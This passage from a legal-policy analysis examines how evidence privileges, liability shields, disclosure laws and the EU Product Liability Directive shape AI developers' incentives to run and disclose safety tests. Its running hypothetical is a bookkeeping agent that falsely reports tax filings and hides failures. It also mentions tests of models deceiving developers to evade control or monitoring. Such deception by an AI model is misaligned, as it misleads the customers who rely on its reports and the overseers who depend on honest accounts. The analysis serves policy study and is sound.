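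The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed manufacturing plants for a 1998 evaluation and found little sign that the laws had this effect. This suggests that other motives, such as avoiding fines and accidents, mattered more to the decision to audit. But a state privilege does not generally bind a federal court hearing a federal claim, so companies may have been afraid and still have seen little benefit in the laws. In 1995, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also began reducing penalties nationwide for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations, which would have narrowed any difference between states.

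Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, studied which facilities reported violations to the EPA under that policy. Facilities were more likely to report if they had recently faced enforcement, and if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they reported. Both regulatory pressure and protection from punishment therefore seem to have encouraged disclosure. The study concerns reporting, so it cannot show whether immunity led companies to look for more violations.

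More audits might not have reduced pollution. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011), in *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-Term Compliance?*, found no evidence of a lasting improvement in compliance at manufacturing plants in Michigan. A better test of the chilling effect would follow the same plants before and after a state changed its law, and count audits, reported violations and repairs separately. Researchers could make the same comparison for AI developers if some jurisdictions protected pressure tests and others did not, although most large developers sell the same models everywhere.

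### Meta's internal research

Meta is the closest example of a large technology company whose own studies became evidence against it. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research, including a slide with the finding that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. States and families later relied on Meta's internal documents in lawsuits, including the two that led to jury verdicts in March 2026.

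In September 2025, the Washington Post reported on allegations that current and former Meta employees had made to Congress. They said the company's lawyers had responded to the leak by screening, editing and sometimes vetoing research into children's safety in virtual reality. Meta replied that the employees had selected examples to fit a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety and well-being of young people, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022.

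A ruling the next month provides stronger evidence of motive, because it rests on messages from the time rather than employees' later recollections. Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court held that Meta could not use attorney–client privilege to withhold certain documents in a case about harm to teenagers. She found that lawyers had advised researchers to remove or block findings in order to limit the company's liability. Meta disagreed, saying that the exchanges were routine legal advice and that it had not deleted any findings. The ruling also shows that a company's attempt to protect research through lawyers can become evidence against it.

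Another episode shows why the cause is hard to isolate. According to court filings unsealed in November 2025, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 to study people who stopped using Facebook for a week. Participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the result. The claimants allege that Meta buried evidence of harm, while Meta says the method was flawed. Meta cannot have stopped the study in response to Haugen's leak or the wave of lawsuits that followed, because both came later. It could have acted to protect its reputation or because the research was flawed.

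After 2021, Meta had reason to fear further leaks, hostile press coverage and new regulation as well as lawsuits, and it later cut thousands of jobs. The number of studies it approved does not settle the matter, because a company can approve many studies while refusing to ask the questions most likely to produce damaging answers. A list of the proposals Meta rejected or rewrote, with dates and reasons, would be much more useful. If lawyers had mainly blocked studies on subjects already in litigation, while equally embarrassing studies on other subjects went ahead, that would suggest the cause was concern about liability rather than reputation.

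## Laws that shield tests, reward them or require them

A legislature that wants developers to keep testing can shield test results from use in court, give developers that test or publish their results some protection from liability, or require them to test or publish. Each approach affects whether an injured customer can still prove a claim and whether developers have a reason to run honest tests.

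### The privilege for self-criticism

In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a patient's estate asked for the minutes of meetings at which hospital staff had reviewed the case. A federal trial court in Washington refused, holding that it would order disclosure only in exceptional circumstances. It reasoned that doctors would not criticise one another candidly if their remarks could become evidence of malpractice. Some other courts extended this reasoning into a "self-critical analysis" privilege for organisations that examine their own failings.

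A pressure test seems to fit that description, but the privilege is unlikely to cover it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured sailor asked for the minutes of safety meetings held before his accident. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, set four conditions for the privilege, if it existed at all. The document must come from critical self-analysis, the public must have a strong interest in the free flow of such information, disclosure must threaten that flow, and the organisation must have meant the document to be confidential and kept it confidential.

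The court held that routine safety reviews do not qualify. Companies already have good reasons to look for dangers, such as avoiding accidents and the resulting lawsuits, so the prospect of disclosure would rarely stop them. A published system card fails the confidentiality condition. An unpublished pressure test could meet that condition, but it looks much like a routine safety review.

Courts also resist new privileges because each one keeps relevant evidence from a jury. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to protect the confidential reviews that universities use in tenure decisions. It thought the effect on reviewers' candour was speculative and that Congress was better placed to weigh the competing interests. In 2000, the Ninth Circuit noted that it had never recognised the self-critical analysis privilege, so a developer would be unwise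 to rely on it when deciding whether to run a test.

### Shields that Congress wrote

Congress has created narrower privileges with clearer conditions. Section 1691c-1 of title 15 of the US Code, for example, covers lenders that test themselves for unlawful discrimination. A bank might send two people with similar finances but different ethnic backgrounds to ask about a loan, then compare how its staff treat them. Neither applicants nor government agencies can use the results in a case under the same lending law if the bank has identified any possible violation and "has taken, or is taking, appropriate corrective action".

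The privilege has no separate exception for recklessness, but the repair condition has much of the same effect, because a bank that finds discrimination and ignores it cannot claim the privilege. Under the implementing regulation, the privilege also does not cover the bank's loan files, the fact that it ran a test, or the method it used.

Under a similar rule, the developer of the bookkeeping agent that falsely reported a tax filing could keep the test result out of court if it had installed the program that compares the agent's reports with its activity logs. But if the developer had rejected the program to save money, the roofing company could use the result against the developer. Courts would have to decide whether a partial repair was "appropriate", and they might find that the developer's weaker automatic check was not.

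But the lending rule, if applied to AI, would discourage developers from publishing system cards. A bank loses the privilege if it releases any part of the results to the public or relies on them in its defence. A version for AI would have to let developers publish a finding without losing the privilege.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects information that hospitals and other healthcare providers prepare for and report to patient safety organisations, which study errors across many providers. The privilege applies in state and federal courts but does not cover medical records or other information that exists separately from the reporting system. A judge can release protected material in a criminal case if it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere.

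Unlike the lending rule, the Act does not require a repair in return for protection, and it has no exception for recklessness in civil suits. A hospital can therefore keep its analysis confidential even if it did nothing about the danger. The shared organisation is the more attractive feature for AI, because a developer could report that its agent hides failed filings and the organisation could warn other developers without naming the one that reported. Customers would benefit from any repairs, but a customer who had already suffered a loss would have less evidence.

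Such a shield can also conflict with disclosure laws. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court held that the Act did not protect medical incident reports that state law required hospitals to keep. If Congress copied the Act for AI, courts might also refuse to protect reports that state law required developers to make.

### Repairs after an injury and tests run by lawyers

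Federal Rule of Evidence 407 limits the use of a company's post-injury repairs as evidence against it. If the bookkeeping developer installed the log checker a week after the roofing company's loss, the roofing company could not use that decision to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. It could use the decision to contradict a witness or, if the developer disputed that the checker was feasible, to show that it was.

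The rule has no exception for reckless companies, but it excludes little evidence. It does not cover a pressure test that the developer ran before the loss. Several federal appeals courts have also declined to apply it to a company's analysis after an accident, as opposed to the repair itself. The developer could therefore keep the new checker out of evidence, but not necessarily the retest that led to it. California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's equivalent rule does not apply to strict product-liability claims.

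Attorney–client privilege gives stronger protection, but only to communications made to obtain or give legal advice. According to Eichen and colleagues, most courts ask whether the main purpose was legal or commercial. Engineers who test every version of an agent to improve it have a commercial purpose, and involving a lawyer does not change that. A test to check compliance with a particular law is more likely to be protected. Eichen and colleagues think courts would probably protect a test done at a lawyer's direction to inform legal advice, but no court had ruled on this when they wrote.

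A developer that shows a jury only the favourable results of a confidential test risks having to disclose the rest. Attorney-client privilege has an exception for communications made to further a crime or fraud, but none for recklessness. So a developer could ask its lawyer about a dangerous result, ignore the advice and still keep the conversation private.

### The RISE Act's exchange of immunity for disclosure

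U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act) in June 2025. It would make developers immune from civil liability for certain AI errors if, before release, they published a model card and the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. They could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction. They would also have to give professional users clear documentation of known limitations and failure modes.

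The immunity covers errors only when a "learned professional", such as a licensed accountant or doctor, uses the product to serve a client. The roofing company ran the bookkeeping agent itself, so the immunity would not affect its claim. If the company had hired an accountant who used the agent, the developer might be immune, because the bill expressly counts deceptive output as an error. The company could still sue the accountant, but if the accountant had reasonably relied on the agent, the company might not recover damages from anyone.

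The bill excludes recklessness and wilful misconduct from the immunity and preserves state-law claims of fraud and knowing misrepresentation. A claimant who could otherwise have sued for negligence would therefore have to prove recklessness. The card that the developer published to get immunity would also be the claimant's first evidence that it knew of the danger. A developer with an unflattering result would still gain from publishing, since ordinary claims would be barred, but it would have good reason to describe the result mildly.

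Two details also weaken the incentive to test. The model card must be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's industry peers, so the standard would fall if those peers all tested less. And a developer must update the card within 30 days only after it "discovers" a new and material failure mode, so a developer that never retests a repaired agent may never have to update its card.

PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* listed the bill as still in committee in mid-2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

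A similar bill before the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444, would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would need to have published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and to have followed the protocol. PPC Land reports that OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

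Developers may benefit from good records even without immunity. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that thorough safety documentation lowers the legal exposure of responsible developers. They cite nuclear security research in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that comprehensive governance records could reduce liability and improve access to insurance. This is plausible when the records show that a developer found and fixed a danger, but it offers little reassurance to a developer whose records show a danger it could not fully remove.

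Kierans and colleagues also point to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps liability for nuclear accidents, as a model for encouraging developers to accept certification. A cap is better for victims than immunity because they can still recover damages up to the limit. A cap high enough for catastrophes would not reduce the roofing company's compensation, so it would not relieve the developer's fear of ordinary lawsuits.

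### How California's SB 813 lost its legal shield

California's SB 813 began as a much stronger reward than the RISE Act. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version in which private organisations approved by the attorney general would certify AI models. A valid certificate would have been a defence to claims for personal injury and property damage unless the developer had committed intentional misconduct, so it would have protected a reckless developer.

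The committee's analysis objected that immunity reduces the incentive to take care and makes injured people bear losses they did not cause. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying organisations. The state's Chamber of Commerce and its association of claimants' lawyers, which usually oppose each other, both opposed the bill. By May 2025, the defence had become a presumption, which claimants could rebut, that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

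Governor Gavin Newsom signed a very different bill on 9 September 2026, without the defence or the presumption. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a system for designating independent verification organisations, but developers do not have to use them. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

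Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls this clause unclear but suggests that courts might treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause probably makes it harder for a claimant to keep an audit out of evidence. It doesn't specify how much weight the court should give the audit, or stop the claimant from using the auditor's findings.

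A companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to report their results, the remedies for any deficiencies and whether the company followed its own safety standards. Auditors must keep the reports for at least ten years. The bookkeeping developer would have a better defence if it commissioned such an audit and repaired the faults, but if it ignored them, the roofing company could seek the report in discovery. This gives the developer a reasonable incentive to repair faults. But the audits concern the controls needed to comply with state law, so they may never cover whether a bookkeeping agent lies about tax returns.

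### What California and New York require developers to publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report may appear in a system card. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex is based on this duty. These developers' transparency reports must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under the framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

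The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A bookkeeping agent that hides failed tax filings falls far short of this definition, but a test of whether a model deceives its developer to escape control could fall within it.

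The rule on false statements has the same limit. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead the public about whether it follows its framework. Both prohibitions exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest but unreasonable statement isn't exempt, so the state doesn't have to prove recklessness.

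A developer could break this rule by publishing a low rate of deception and hiding a retest that found a much higher one, if the test concerned loss of control. The rule would be harder to apply to a developer that published neither result, because it concerns statements. The law also does not prescribe any test for lying. The economic models suggest that a duty to disclose results can discourage developers from testing unless the law also requires the test.

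SB 53 requires developers to report certain serious safety incidents to the state, including some in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. The definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a developer can run a pressure test without having to treat every lie it provokes as an incident.

Only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, and the money does not go to injured customers. The law helps claimants mainly by letting them quote the published reports. It gives developers no immunity, so a reckless developer can face both a penalty and private lawsuits.

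New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows California's approach, with published frameworks and state enforcement, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. So it too is better suited to informing regulators about catastrophic dangers than to compensating a business for a false report.

### Audit requirements and the uncertain federal position

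Illinois' SB 315 addresses outside audits, and Congress has considered them too. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a draft that would have required large frontier developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Developers would also have had to disclose the risks they assessed, the results and their response before each release.

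An auditor with full access could notice if a developer had published only its best result. That would address the main weakness of voluntary cards. But the auditors would check whether the developer followed its own safety plan, so a developer whose plan did not include a test for lying could pass the audit without running one.

The draft would also have blocked state laws for three years if they regulated how developers build models. It would have preserved general consumer-protection statutes, such as the one that much of Florida's case against OpenAI relies on. The sponsors later divided the draft into separate bills. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require published information, plans for severe risks, incident reports and independent review. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors,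 said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

Other proposals would affect lawsuits more directly. Senate negotiators have considered a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In October, a House Democrat released a draft proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026). Democrats then won majorities in both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is still unclear what AI policy they will pursue.

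### Europe's code of practice and product-liability rules

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Those that follow its safety chapter report their evaluations to the EU's AI Office but publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the regulator can learn much more than customers do. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching the Act. Following the code does not protect a developer from claims for compensation.

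The EU's new Product Liability Directive does more for some injured people. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so recklessness makes no difference to compensation.

A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. The developer can rebut these presumptions.

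The court also presumes a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulty proving it because the technology is complex. A claim could therefore succeed even if the developer has no pressure test to disclose.

A developer may escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, although member states can limit this defence. Because the standard is objective, a developer that never looked for the defect could not rely on its own ignorance if an available test would have revealed it. The Directive therefore reduces the legal advantage of not testing, and it also gives claimants a way to obtain any test results that exist.

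It would not protect the roofing company, however, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to certain property and data. A lost business loan does not qualify. The company would need a claim in contract or under national fault rules. The EU had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with fault-based claims but, as Kierans and colleagues note, abandoned it in early 2025.

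The table compares how the main American and European rules treat reckless developers, how useful they are to an injured customer and how they affect testing.

| Rule | Reckless conduct | Use of test results by an injured customer | Incentive to test honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critical analysis privilege | No clear exception | Usually possible, because most courts resist the privilege | Weak, because protection is unpredictable |
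| Lending self-test privilege | Ignoring a violation forfeits protection | Results unavailable; business records available | Strong for companies willing to make repairs |
| Patient Safety Act | No exception in civil suits | Analysis unavailable; original records available | Strong for testing, weaker for repair |
| Rule 407 | No exception | Earlier tests available | Little direct effect |
| Attorney–client privilege | Exception only for crime or fraud | Legal advice unavailable; facts available | Encourages confidential testing |
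| RISE Act, not enacted | Loses immunity | Published card available | Encourages a first test more than a retest |
| SB 813 | No immunity to lose | Audit may be available in discovery | Modest |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No immunity to lose | Published summaries available | Applies mainly to catastrophic risk |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Irrelevant to compensation | Courts can order disclosure | Reduces the advantage of ignorance |

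### What a shield could hide from victims

The main objection to shielding tests is that AI developers already control most of the evidence. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng describe a "Catch-22" in which claimants cannot justify a request for evidence without first seeing more of it. They list seven advantages that developers hold: access to the model, its data, documentation and usage logs, plus expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. They call the result the privatisation of proof, because companies rather than courts come to decide what a claimant can show.

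Two courts reached different results on whether a defendant could examine the source code of TrueAllele, a program prosecutors used to interpret DNA evidence. A California court refused access, partly because published studies had already tested the program. A New Jersey court later granted it in *State v. Pickett*, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies. The defence could also point to a similar program, where examining the code had revealed a choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt.

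A developer's system card resembles those studies in some ways. It gives the claimant a starting point, but the developer chose the tests and decided what to report. If a law shielded the unpublished results, a claimant might have to accept the developer's summary of its own product.

Such a shield would also remove a useful compromise. Cen and colleagues observe that one kind of access can often substitute for another, so a developer that wants to protect its source code could hand over internal test results or allow supervised testing instead. Internal results are relatively easy for the developer to produce and for the claimant to understand. If they were privileged, the parties would have to argue over more sensitive material.

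Cen and colleagues propose a test for deciding what a developer should disclose. The court first asks whether the claimant needs more access and could prove the claim with it. It then compares two ratios:

benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access ≥ benefit of minimum access ÷ risk of minimum access

The benefit is what the claimant would otherwise have to spend to get equivalent access. The risk is the expected financial harm to the developer from granting access. Minimum access is what the claimant needs to reproduce the events behind the claim. The developer can offer a safer alternative that serves the same purpose, or let the court draw an adverse inference instead.

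Suppose the roofing company requests the pressure-test report. Disclosure would save the company the $60,000 cost of reproducing the test, but would create a $10,000 risk for the developer of exposing trade secrets. The ratio of savings to risk is 6. Minimum access, a supervised session with the same version of the agent, would save the company $40,000 at the same risk, a ratio of 4. The proposal therefore favours disclosing the report.

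The result depends on what courts count as a risk. Cen and colleagues give the loss of a trade secret as an example but define the risk in monetary terms. If the developer could add $100,000 in expected damages to that risk, the ratio for the report would fall to about 0.5. The most incriminating tests would then be the easiest to withhold. Courts using this approach should exclude the cost of losing the case.

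### Protecting the test but not the release

Supporters of a shield can reply that it doesn't have to hide the underlying facts. The lending and patient-safety laws leave ordinary business and medical records open to discovery, and attorney–client privilege lets a claimant question employees about what they know. A similar law for AI could protect the pressure-test report but not customers' complaints, activity logs, sales promises or the decision to release.

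The roofing company would still have a reasonable negligence case without the dishonesty rate. It could use the tax authority's records and any evidence that managers had refused to pay for the log checker.

Recklessness is harder to prove without the test. If the chief product officer learned about the false reports only from the protected result, the claimant might have no other proof of what the officer knew. The minutes of the release meeting might also discuss the result, and if a judge removed those passages, an informed decision could look innocent. For claimants to be able to prove that the release was reckless, the shield would have to allow evidence of what the decision-makers had learned from the test.

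Claimants may also struggle to establish the facts on their own. They can rerun a pressure test only while the model is still available, and developers change and retire models. Even then, the test can cost more than the claim is worth. If the roofing company lost $30,000, it would not spend $60,000 to reproduce a result that the developer already had. A fair shield would require developers to preserve the version they sold and give claimants affordable access to it.

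A legislature could instead borrow the structure of Rule 407, which forbids one use of the evidence and permits others. A claimant could use a pressure test to prove a defect, negligence or the developer's awareness of the danger. The test alone could not justify punitive damages if the developer had published the result, made a reasonable repair and retested the product. A developer that ignored the finding or hid the retest would lose this protection. Claimants could still recover compensation, and developers would face a smaller added penalty for having known of the danger, but the parties would still dispute which repairs were reasonable.

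*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also recommends safe harbours for third-party evaluators. Such a rule could stop a developer from suing researchers or closing their accounts for testing its model in good faith. It would lead to more tests without taking any evidence from victims. But outsiders without early access can test a model only after its release, which is too late to show what the developer knew when releasing it.
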